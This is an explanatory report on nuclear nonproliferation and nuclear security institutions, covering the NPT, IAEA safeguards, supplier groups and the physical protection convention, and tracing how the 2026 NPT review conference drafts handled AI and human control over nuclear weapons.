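# Nuclear Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security Institutions Facing AI and Other New Technologies

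## Which institutions control nuclear weapons, materials and knowledge?

A few treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, two groups of exporting states and a body of national law limit who can obtain nuclear weapons. The oldest of these is a 1946 US law that imposed secrecy on the country's nuclear weapons research. Most of the rest developed around the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the IAEA, which inspects civil nuclear activities and advises states on safety and security. Some of these institutions deal with nuclear material, others with trade in equipment or crimes such as theft, and a few with information. Material gets the most attention because a nuclear weapon cannot work without fissile material.

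### Why material comes first

Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, together called fissile material here, and neither can be mined. Only 0.7 percent of the uranium in natural ore is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own mass) that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share by physical means, because isotopes of one element behave alike in chemical reactions. Plutonium does not occur in nature, as the introductory guide in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) explains. It forms in uranium inside a running reactor, and reprocessing chemically separates it from the used fuel.

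Both processes have civilian uses. The most common power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and the technology that makes this fuel can also make material for weapons. According to the guide, enriching uranium from 0.7 to 13.5 percent takes as much effort as enriching it from 13.5 to 90 percent. A state with a civil enrichment plant is therefore closer to making weapons material than it would appear from the percentages alone. But the plants need specialized equipment, which exporters can refuse to sell and inspectors can ask to see.

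A state that wants a weapon can build such plants, either openly as part of a power program or in secret. A terrorist group almost certainly cannot, and would have to steal material that a state had made. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, consider a modern weapon likely to be beyond any non-state group. But because some of the relevant information has long been public, they do not rule out a crude device, and they treat access to material as the main bottleneck. A group that sabotages a power plant to release radiation needs no weapon material, so the barrier to such an attack is the plant's protection.

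### The NPT bargain

The NPT divides states into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, a definition that fits the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty has eleven articles in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the copy that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs keeps online, and the core of the bargain is in five of them:

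- Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any other state make or acquire them.
- Under Article II, all other parties promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them.
- Under Article III, those other parties accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Every party also agrees to supply nuclear material and specially designed equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only where safeguards apply.
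- Article IV recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it.
- Under Article VI, every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's rules on information are uneven. Giving another government a weapon design would surely count as assistance under Article I, but that article binds only the nuclear-weapon states. Article II forbids the other parties to receive such help, without forbidding them to give it. The supply condition in Article III applies to material and equipment but not to know-how, while Article IV lists scientific and technological information among the things parties should share.

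States have argued over Article IV for decades, and *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) traces their positions. Developing states, above all those in the Non-Aligned Movement, read the article as a duty to share nuclear technology without discrimination, and they regularly complain that export controls infringe it. The United States has replied that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's nonproliferation aims, and France has argued in the past that Article IV rights cover only non-sensitive items. China, itself a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, took the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on it in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support. Any new restriction on nuclear knowledge would probably face the same objection.

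The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties if one counts North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal remains legally contested. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel has not confirmed having them. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. They meet roughly every five years to review it. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) reports that in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on an outcome.

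### Safeguards and nuclear security

Safeguards exist because a government might cheat. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard form since 1971, a state declares all its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration using accounts, measurements, seals and cameras. Older agreements covered only specified items, and India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this kind. The additional protocol, introduced later, gives inspectors wider access and more information so that they can look for undeclared activities.

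Nearly all non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In March 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counted only three without one (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia), and 144 states with an additional protocol in force. If a state breaches its agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can find it in non-compliance, as it did with Iran in 2025.

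In nuclear security, the adversary is a thief, a saboteur, or an employee who helps one. Each state is responsible for protecting its own sites, and the IAEA acts as an adviser. The agency's main recommendations on physical protection are in a document called INFCIRC/225. The current version dates from 2011 and is being revised. The agency also sends expert missions to states that ask for them. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organization in Washington, counts more than 100 such missions since 1996. An IAEA inspector can report a government if plutonium is missing from its accounts, but the agency cannot order that government to improve physical protection at its sites.

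The two systems overlap, since good records of nuclear material help to reveal both theft and diversion. Neither is very well suited to war, and NTI observes that deliberate attacks by states on nuclear plants fall outside the IAEA's traditional security role.

### Suppliers, criminal law and secrecy

Article III of the NPT covers specially designed equipment but does not define it. Fifteen states worked out a definition in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, in informal meetings chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. They drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. The group, now called the Zangger Committee, still maintains the list.

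The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device and showed that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. In 1992, the group added a second control list, for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses. It did so after Iraq, a party to the NPT, bought unlisted items and used them to build listed ones. The group's guidelines also cover software and "technology", the export-control term for the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item.

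Both bodies describe their rules as not legally binding in their own accounts, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. Each government writes these rules into its national legislation and decides its own license applications. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have effective domestic controls, but it does not impose either group's list.

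Two treaties require their parties to punish nuclear crimes. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as amended in 2005, covers theft, smuggling and sabotage, and also requires parties to protect civil material and facilities. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, adopted in 2005, covers possessing or using radioactive material, or attacking a nuclear facility, with intent to cause serious harm.

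No treaty sets a common standard of secrecy for weapons information. Each state has its own law, and the American one is unusually strict. It classifies nuclear weapons information as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists unless officials declassify it.

| Institution | What it controls | Does it bind? | Whom it binds | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Conduct of states (transferring, making or acquiring weapons); supply of material and equipment | Yes | Its 191 parties, with separate duties for the nuclear-weapon states | A majority of all parties must approve, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA Board; only states that ratify are bound |
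| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material, and the facilities that hold it | Yes, once an agreement is in force | The state that concluded the agreement | The IAEA and the state agree on changes; an additional protocol widens access |
| IAEA nuclear security program | Conduct: how states protect material, facilities and sensitive information | No | Nobody directly; states may adopt the guidance in national law | The IAEA revises its guidance with its member states |
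| Amended physical protection convention | Material and facilities; conduct of offenders | Yes | Its parties, which then bind operators and individuals | Two-thirds of all parties adopt an amendment; it takes effect, for those that ratify, once two-thirds have done so |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | Conduct of offenders | Yes | Its parties, which must make the acts crimes | By consensus if possible, otherwise by two-thirds of all parties; ratification as in the row above |
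| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Material, equipment, software and technology, including dual-use items | No | 48 governments have committed themselves politically | Consensus |
| Zangger Committee | Material and equipment | No | 39 member states have committed themselves politically | Consensus |
| National secrecy law | Information | Yes | People under that state's jurisdiction | The legislature amends the law; officials classify and declassify |

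The last column matters when technology moves fast. The parties have never amended the NPT, and the 2005 amendment to the physical protection convention did not enter into force until 2016. The Zangger Committee last changed its list in November 2025. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reviewed both its lists between 2010 and 2013 and agreed on 54 amendments. On this record, the voluntary lists are much easier to update than the treaties, though a single government can block a change because decisions require consensus. Political tension has lately kept the Nuclear Suppliers Group from agreeing even on the public statement that used to follow its annual meeting.

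### Matching protection to the material

States do not guard all nuclear material equally. They follow a graded approach, in which protection rises with the harm that theft or sabotage could cause. For theft, the physical protection convention sorts material into three categories by type, quantity and enrichment. In the consolidated text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2008), Category I, the most sensitive, begins at:

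- 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium;
- 5 kilograms of unirradiated uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more;
- 2 kilograms of unirradiated uranium-233, another fissile isotope, which reactors can make from thorium.

Smaller amounts fall into Category II or III. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is never in Category I, whatever the quantity. Fuel that gives off strong radiation after use in a reactor may drop one category because it is hard to handle. The 1980 original, which is on the website of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, contains the same thresholds.

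An annex sets protection requirements for each category of material in international transport. While a shipment is in storage along the way, Category III material must be kept in an area with controlled access. Category II material also needs constant surveillance, a physical barrier and a limited number of entry points. Category I material needs all of this, plus trustworthiness checks on everyone with access and guards in close communication with response forces. These checks matter because insiders took part in nearly every documented theft or act of sabotage whose details NTI could establish.

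National law applies these duties to carriers and storage sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission copied the annex word for word into its own rules as *Appendix E to Part 73*. The category table does not cover information. The convention requires parties to keep confidential any information that other states give them in confidence, but it has no scale for ranking a design file or a set of plant drawings.

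### Where new technology comes in

Four terms from the debate about AI and knowledge recur below. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, so the group keeps changing. An open-weight model is one whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot recall it. Uplift is the ability that a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools and sources. It is hard to measure. Some experts whom Case Lackner and Kara consulted in 2025 pointed out that older software could also sift large amounts of data, and it remained uncertain how much the newest models added. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and personal contact and that written instructions do not fully convey, such as a machinist's feel for a particular lathe.

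New technology can change the threat to nuclear facilities, the spread of weapons knowledge, or the tools inspectors use. Guards and regulators have to deal with drones, cyberattacks and AI-assisted planning, using recommendations that, in NTI's judgment, were written in 2011 with little anticipation of such threats. Export controls and secrecy law are the relevant rules when a weapon design travels as a computer file or an AI model can explain a controlled process. Software that sorts satellite images or surveillance footage for IAEA inspectors changes how the agency verifies a state's declaration, but not the state's duty to make one.

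## What has the NPT review cycle said about emerging technologies since 2015?

The parties to the NPT have not agreed on any wording about emerging technologies since 2015. Their review conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without a substantive outcome document, which they last adopted in 2010. But governments have said a good deal about these technologies in drafts, working papers and speeches. Most of it concerns artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to their forces. In May 2026, a call for human control over nuclear weapons appeared in three successive drafts but was removed the day before the conference closed.

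### How a review conference produces a text

Article VIII of the NPT provides for regular conferences to review how the treaty is working. The 2026 agenda, included in a document collection from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), largely follows the treaty's articles, with a further item on strengthening its implementation and persuading the remaining states to join.

A preparatory committee, open to all parties, meets in the years before each review conference. In 2000 the parties agreed that its third session should make every effort to produce recommendations by consensus, and the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Note explicative* (2025) repeats this rule. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 sessions all ended without agreement on substance. In 2023, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Russia and Iran objected even to the chair's factual summary,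 which by custom would have become an official working paper.

At the conference itself, three main committees deal with disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. According to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from MP-IDSA, a defense research institute in New Delhi, each committee's chair drafts a report from the discussion, and the conference president assembles the final document from these reports. Adopting the document requires consensus, so any state can block it.

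Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided over the 2026 conference, circulated a "zero draft" on 6 May, in the second week. In 2022 the first such text had appeared only in the last week. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy 2026) reports that the main committees could not agree on recommendations and adopted purely procedural reports. Viet then took his second revision to the full conference for comment, starting with the preamble, and after two sessions delegates had not reached the end of it. On 19 May he moved the talks behind closed doors. Elbahtimy argues that reading a text in order works badly because each government cares intensely about a few paragraphs and wants to trade the others for them. It also means that a sentence on AI can be lost because the document failed for some other reason.

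An outcome document is a political commitment and does not change the treaty, which has a separate and much harder amendment procedure. If every party accepted the document, lawyers can also cite it as evidence of how the parties understand their obligations. Governments disagree about how long such commitments last. At a preparatory meeting in 2019, the United States objected to reaffirming past commitments. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that the zero draft reaffirmed the validity of the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010, and that most delegations welcomed this. Rauf notes that by the last drafts, the parties would only have "recalled" those decisions.

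If a conference fails, the treaty's own obligations continue unchanged, and the drafts have no formal standing.

### From 2015 to the eve of the 2026 conference

According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the 2015 conference broke down because the United States blocked consensus over a proposed meeting on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. That dispute had nothing to do with new technology. Governments and analysts now cite the 2022 draft final document as a precedent on emerging technologies. *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026) recalls that the draft urged more regular dialogue on what these technologies mean for nuclear risks. Russia rejected the document because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupied.

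The parties never adopted the call for dialogue, but a group of 14 states cited it in a 2025 working paper as a call made at the 2022 conference, without mentioning that the text had failed. In 2026, some delegations also treated the unadopted 2022 wording on nuclear security as a minimum. They complained that a new draft had dropped the language on cybersecurity and on protecting facilities against theft and sabotage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

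The preparatory meetings added little on emerging technologies. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) cautions at the start that it is not agreed language. It sorts views by how widely states held them, from "States parties" through "many" to "some", and its disarmament passages mention emerging technology only under "some". Some states raised the unknown impact of disruptive technologies on nuclear deterrence, and some wanted the nuclear-weapon states to do more to keep AI and offensive cyber capabilities from multiplying nuclear risks.

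Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists 42 papers, only one of which has emerging technologies in its title. The Non-Aligned Movement's eight papers all have titles on long-standing subjects such as nuclear testing, safeguards and security assurances. In speeches, Thailand warned that AI in command and control could lead to catastrophic escalation, and Brazil warned that it makes nuclear use more likely.

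The Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament* (2025) is the only paper with emerging technologies in its title. Its 14 sponsors, none of which has nuclear weapons of its own, include Sweden, Germany, Japan, Kazakhstan and Argentina. They discuss the risks of three technologies. Flawed or biased AI could lead decision-makers to misread a crisis, a cyberattack could plant a false warning of incoming missiles, and an attack on satellites could blind the early-warning systems that depend on them.

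The sponsors ask several things of the nuclear-weapon states:

- to commit, or recommit, to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons;
- to refrain from attacking or interfering with one another's command and control systems;
- to report regularly on what they are doing about the risks of emerging technologies;
- to carry out independent "fail-safe" reviews of the safety, security and reliability of their weapons and related systems, if they have not yet done so.

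About a third of the paper covers the technologies' benefits, mainly for verification. The sponsors want all parties to discuss how the IAEA could use AI, cyber and space technologies. They say that managing emerging technologies can support disarmament, but concede that it is "not a direct implementation of article VI", the disarmament article.

A second group, the 12-member Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, wrote much less about the subject. Its *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) lists eleven possible steps to reduce nuclear risk. The eighth is to minimize vulnerabilities related to "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities", and it does not mention AI by name. Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands belong to both groups, so the groups differ more in emphasis than in political alignment.

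### Pledges on human control

By 2026, all the nuclear-weapon states except Russia had publicly accepted some version of the principle that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference, the United States, France and the United Kingdom committed to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. In November 2024, the United States and China pledged to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control. The Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament welcomed both statements.

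The 2024 pledge applies only to the decision itself, while the 2022 pledge also covers actions that inform the decision, which seem to include early warning and intelligence analysis. Neither pledge is a treaty obligation, and neither came with a way to verify compliance.

Other governments tried to get a broader commitment through the UN General Assembly. In the autumn of 2025, Mexico brought the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, a resolution pressing the nuclear-armed states to maintain human control over nuclear command, control and communications. The Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command in December.

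Political conditions for such texts had worsened by then, as shown by the vote on another 2025 resolution, which covered military AI more generally. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. In 2025 it voted against, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation objected to what it saw as a first step toward "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. Because that objection concerns who makes rules about AI, a government could hold it and still promise to keep humans in control of its own launch decisions.

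### What happened to the wording in 2026

Viet's first draft and its four revisions appeared within 17 days. Two unofficial, user-generated comparisons, both titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), give the full wording of the first three versions. One covers the zero draft and Rev.1, and the other covers Rev.2. Their text matches the fragments that the United Nations, the Arms Control Association and Elbahtimy quote. The source for Rev.3 is Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), and the source for Rev.4 is the United Nations' press account of the final session, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

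| Draft | Human control | Emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | States should work toward measures against the risks; the examples are entanglement of conventional and strategic forces, and interference in command and control |
| Rev.1, 13 May | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | The same, with the addition "in particular artificial intelligence" |
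| Rev.2, 17 May | As in Rev.1, but "full and effective" | AI still named; both examples gone; a new aim of maximizing benefits for disarmament and nonproliferation |
| Rev.3, 21 May | None | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev.4, 22 May | None | The same phrase as in Rev.3 |

Rev.1 was more explicit about AI than the zero draft but narrower about human control. Several delegations had complained that the zero draft did too little about AI in command and control, and Viet responded by naming AI in the text. Several had also asked for a requirement of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rev.1 used that idea in place of control over the weapons themselves, though the states asking for it may have wanted both. This wording was closer to what the nuclear-weapon states had already promised, and Rev.1 welcomed their statements. It also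 left more room for automation, since a government could hand warning, targeting or maintenance to software and still say that a person decides.

Rev.2 strengthened one adjective and cut the two concrete examples. It also mentioned benefits for the first time in this paragraph.

Rev.3 no longer mentioned human control or named AI. The phrase about discussing risks and benefits remained as one topic in a longer list, and it applied to nuclear-weapon states, which were now only to "explore voluntary measures". Rauf dates the removal of the AI language to the final draft of 22 May, a day later. Elbahtimy's earlier date is more convincing, because he published his analysis on the day Rev.3 came out and quoted the replacement phrase, which also appears in the UN account of Rev.4.

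The language on human control may have been dropped partly to shorten the text. Viet cut the operative paragraphs from 93 in Rev.2 to 45 in Rev.3, removing many detailed passages unrelated to technology, including a call for the lowest feasible levels of alert. But he included other subjects on which he thought consensus was possible, such as a new procedure for questioning the nuclear-weapon states about their national reports. He evidently did not think including human control was worth the trouble it would cause.

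### Who objected?

Published accounts name only Russia as an opponent of the wording. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary. Rauf writes that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in command and control in earlier drafts and held out for heavily hedged wording. Support was unusually broad, with the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea all backing some version. Cambodia insisted that no automated system may make the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

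Sethi and Samudra conclude more broadly that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. Their evidence does not support so broad a claim, since they name one objector and four of the five states had already made their own pledges.

The other four nuclear-weapon states may also have had a role in removing the sentence. Flatoff and Kimball found that all five worked together to strip the draft of specific commitments on the number and role of their weapons. The United States had just turned against a UN text on military AI. The talks between Rev.2 and Rev.3 took place largely in private, so another delegation could have asked Viet to drop the sentence without leaving a public trace. The evidence for Russia's objection is as strong as second-hand reports can provide, but it is not known whether any other state quietly agreed.

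### Why the conference failed

The main dispute at the conference was over a line in the final draft that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons"; AI did not cause the conference to fail. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, puts more of the blame on Washington for insisting on the language about Iran and resisting the passage on the attacks. Viet said that no single state had blocked consensus. He saw that there was no consensus and did not put the text to a decision.

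The closing statements also suggest that emerging technologies did not prevent consensus. In the United Nations account, the American delegate said his government had been ready to join a consensus on Rev.4, and Russia regretted that Viet never submitted it. Delegates argued about Iran, Ukraine, North Korea and disarmament, and none of those the UN quotes complained about emerging technologies. If the quarrel over Iran had ended differently, the parties would probably have adopted the generic phrase. It would have been their first agreed language on the subject since 2015, though it would have committed them to very little.

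### Has the debate missed the treaty's own subjects?

Before the conference, Schiff and Ashtakala of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that the NPT debate deals overwhelmingly with military uses of new technologies, above all AI in command and control, and neglects what the same technologies can do for verification and civil nuclear power. They wanted a technical dialogue on AI and verification at the conference, and an "AI-Nuclear Safety Center" under an IAEA program to train power plant operators in developing countries.

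The documents mostly support them. Thailand and Brazil spoke about command and control, and the 2024 summary treats AI as a multiplier of nuclear risk. In the 2026 drafts, the AI paragraph was in the disarmament section. The drafts mention "new and emerging nuclear technologies" under peaceful uses, but the examples there are advanced and small modular reactors. The zero draft also contained a sentence saying that safeguards should be evaluated regularly "in light of technological developments", which the comparison with Rev.1 marks as removed or moved.

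The Stockholm Initiative's paper is the clearest exception because it has paragraphs on satellite data, remote sensors and IAEA inspections. The benefits clause in Rev.2 is a smaller exception, and a trace of it remained at the end in the words "risks and benefits".

Even these exceptions do not discuss the possibility that AI could help a government or a group acquire knowledge it needs for a weapon. The Stockholm paper has no paragraph on it, although nonproliferation is in its title. Schiff and Ashtakala do not discuss it either. Like the Stockholm group, they broaden the discussion from military dangers to civilian benefits. The 2026 drafts, if anything, moved toward more openness about knowledge. Rev.1 added "nuclear knowledge sharing and transfer of nuclear technology" to a paragraph on helping developing countries, and the passage on export controls in Rev.2 concerned equipment and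 material.

One reply to the criticism is that a review conference reviews the treaty and has no mandate over technology in general. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, came close to this position. According to an automated news summary on Citizen Portal, she said that governments are discussing AI in command and control in Geneva and other forums, and that the NPT review might not address military AI directly. States have used the same argument on other matters, as in 2024, when some said that assistance to victims of nuclear testing was not relevant to the review.

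The reply is a weak defense of the debate that actually took place. No article of the NPT governs how a nuclear-weapon state organizes its launch decisions, and the link to Article VI is indirect, as the Stockholm group admits. But Articles I and II cover help with making a weapon, Article III covers safeguards, and Article IV covers the exchange of scientific information. A debate that followed the mandate strictly would therefore focus on verification, peaceful uses and the spread of weapons knowledge, and give little attention to command and control.

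The parties have probably emphasized human control over AI and weapons knowledge for political reasons. Demands for human control apply to the five nuclear-weapon states, and most other parties come to these conferences to press them. Discussing AI and weapons knowledge could lead to new restrictions on everyone else, which would revive the old dispute over export controls and the right to peaceful technology. The next preparatory session is in 2028, and the next review conference is due in 2031.

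## How do the physical protection convention and IAEA guidance adapt to new threats?

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material can cover new threats without a change in its text, because it obliges states to protect civil nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage by any means. States decide the details. The IAEA publishes guidance on good protection, which is binding only if a state writes it into a law or an agreement. Each state decides which adversaries its nuclear sites must be able to defeat, and describes them in a document called the design basis threat. A state can change that document in months, whereas the IAEA has not revised its main recommendations since 2011, and the 2005 Amendment to the convention took almost eleven years to enter into force.

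### What the amended convention requires

The 1980 convention's protection duties applied only to nuclear material in international transit (Davenport, 2022, *States Review Nuclear Security Treaty*). The 2005 Amendment extended them to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to nuclear facilities. A new Article 2A gives each state's protection system four aims: prevent theft, find and recover missing material quickly, prevent sabotage, and limit radiation harm if sabotage succeeds.

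The state must pass laws for this purpose, appoint an authority to enforce them, and apply twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L, as far as is "reasonable and practicable". Five of the principles concern responsibility. The state is responsible for protection on its own territory (A) and during international transport until another state takes over (B). It needs a legal framework with licensing, inspections and penalties (C), and a regulator independent of the bodies that promote nuclear power (D). License holders, such as power plant operators, have the main responsibility for putting the measures in place (E). Under three more principles, organizations should give priority to security culture, the attitudes and habits that make staff take security seriously (F), have quality assurance programs (J), and prepare and practice contingency plans (K).

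The remaining four matter most when technology changes:

- Under Principle G, protection "should be based on the State's current evaluation of the threat". A state that learns of a new means of attack and ignores it is not following this principle, even though the convention names no means of attack.
- Principle H, the graded approach, asks the state to consider the current threat as well as the possible harm. If a new tool makes a lightly guarded site easier to sabotage, the state should reconsider how well it guards that site.
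- Principle I, defense in depth, calls for several layers of protection, which can be structural, technical or organizational. A technology that gets an attacker past one layer may be no help with the next.
- Principle L, confidentiality, covers information whose disclosure could compromise physical protection. It applies to a file on a remote server as much as to a paper plan in a safe.

Principle L covers only sensitive nuclear information whose disclosure would make a site easier to break into, such as a guard roster. It does not cover weapon designs, since publishing one would not have that effect.

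The convention defines the material states must protect precisely, but it defines sabotage broadly. The text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026) defines nuclear material by isotope and excludes plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238. Sabotage is any deliberate act against nuclear material or a nuclear facility that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. This definition can cover cyberattacks and drone attacks as well as bombings.

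Specific rules, such as the categories for nuclear material, may become outdated sooner than general ones. Many advanced reactors will run on high-assay low-enriched uranium, which contains up to 20 percent uranium-235 and so stays out of Category I. NTI wants the IAEA to sponsor research on how attractive this fuel would be to thieves, and to write separate guidance on protecting it.

### Reviewing the convention instead of amending it

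Some governments were already calling the convention incomplete in 1999, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005). The parties adopted the Amendment in July 2005. Nicaragua's ratification brought the total to the required two-thirds, or 102 parties (Tabirian 2016, *CPPNM Amendment to Enter Into Force Next Month*), and the Amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016. By March 2022, 129 of the convention's 164 parties had accepted it, leaving the other 35 bound only by the original duties. In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2025), Laura Holgate, a former US ambassador in Vienna, counts just five new ratifications in the two years to mid-2025.

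Article 16 provides a lighter procedure, in which the parties hold a conference to review whether the convention is still adequate under current conditions. The first such conference under the amended text met in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, a year late because of the pandemic, and 106 parties took part. The IAEA's *Outcome Document* (2022) records their concern about "existing and emerging nuclear security threats". It lists "technological developments in general" among the things changing the threat, and adds that new technologies also strengthen security. The parties concluded that the convention was adequate in all its parts.

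The outcome document mentions computer security and advanced reactors, but not drones or AI. It also omits the war in Ukraine, although Russian forces had seized the Zaporizhzhia plant weeks earlier and Russia and Ukraine both attended. The NPT review conference failed that August over references to the same plant. General wording probably helped the parties in Vienna agree, but it committed them to little they had not already accepted.

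The IAEA plans the next review conference for 5–9 April 2027. *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference* (Neakrase, 2025) proposes that the parties consider treating the convention as an "evergreen" document. The text covers theft and sabotage involving armed attackers, bombs, drones, cyberattacks or AI without naming any of these, so states would have to keep changing their defenses but not the treaty. Neakrase also wants the conference to hold a session on current threats, with a closed part for sensitive matters, and to include more up-to-date language on emerging technology in its outcome document.

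Some parties have argued that the review should be limited to physical protection, narrowly defined. Neakrase replies, convincingly as a reading of the text, that the Fundamental Principles also cover security culture, emergency response and the organization of staff. But if the convention is broad enough to be adequate under any conditions, parties can find it adequate whether or not states are actually protected. As Holgate points out, the convention has no mechanism for holding violators to account, so a state that lets its defenses go out of date faces no penalty under it.

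### Who writes the guidance

The IAEA's recommendations are older than the convention. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Case Lackner, 2025) traces them to a first version in 1972. The agency issued an expanded text as INFCIRC/225 in 1975 and has revised it five times, in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and, most recently, 2011.

Since 2006, the IAEA has published its security guidance as the Nuclear Security Series, which has more than 40 publications in four tiers:

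- The Fundamentals, a single publication, set out the objective and essential elements of a national security system.
- The Recommendations are three publications on what states should do. INFCIRC/225 covers nuclear material and facilities, the second covers other radioactive material, and the third covers material that is outside regulatory control, for example because someone has stolen it.
- Implementing Guides explain how to carry out the recommendations in a broad area, such as insider threats.
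- Technical Guidance gives detailed methods for specific tasks.

Government representatives on the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee approve new projects and review the drafts. The *Chair's report* (2025) from the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body, lists 74 participants from 49 countries and five international organizations at the committee's June 2025 meeting. The series is consensus guidance, so each text has to be acceptable to governments with very different nuclear programs.

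Although INFCIRC/225 is not binding, regulators base national rules on it and governments cite it in nuclear supply agreements. According to Case Lackner, some agreements require the parties to follow all future revisions, while many others name one revision or rely only on the document's principles. A new revision therefore applies to some states immediately and to others only after they rewrite a regulation or an agreement. Several advanced nuclear states follow the spirit of INFCIRC/225 without adopting it word for word.

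### The revision now under way

The 2011 text responded to new threats. Bunn, Holgate and colleagues (2020), in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, note that it was the first version to recommend protecting digital systems against cyberattack and running regular exercises in which a mock force attacks a site. By 2020 they were calling for a sixth revision.

The IAEA began reviewing its top publications in 2019. In 2024 it decided to revise all four, the Fundamentals and the three Recommendations, and the committee approved the project plans at the end of that year. The plan for INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), assigns the draft to six committees for review, five of which deal with safety. According to Case Lackner's summary of the mandate, the drafters are to clear up inconsistent definitions and strengthen the text on computer security,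 insiders, emerging threats, resilience in unplanned situations, and technologies that could improve security. The plan repeatedly stresses that the revision is limited.

Experts from member states first met to discuss the drafts in early 2025. According to WNTI, all four drafts were at Step 5, the drafting stage, in June 2025, and another expert meeting was scheduled for August and a larger technical meeting for October. GRS's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, a tracking page kept by a German nuclear safety organization, still listed INFCIRC/225 at Step 5 in February 2026. After drafting, the committees comment, then the member states, then the committees again. The fifth revision took about two years to go from a working draft in January 2009 to publication. At that pace, the sixth would probably not appear before 2028.

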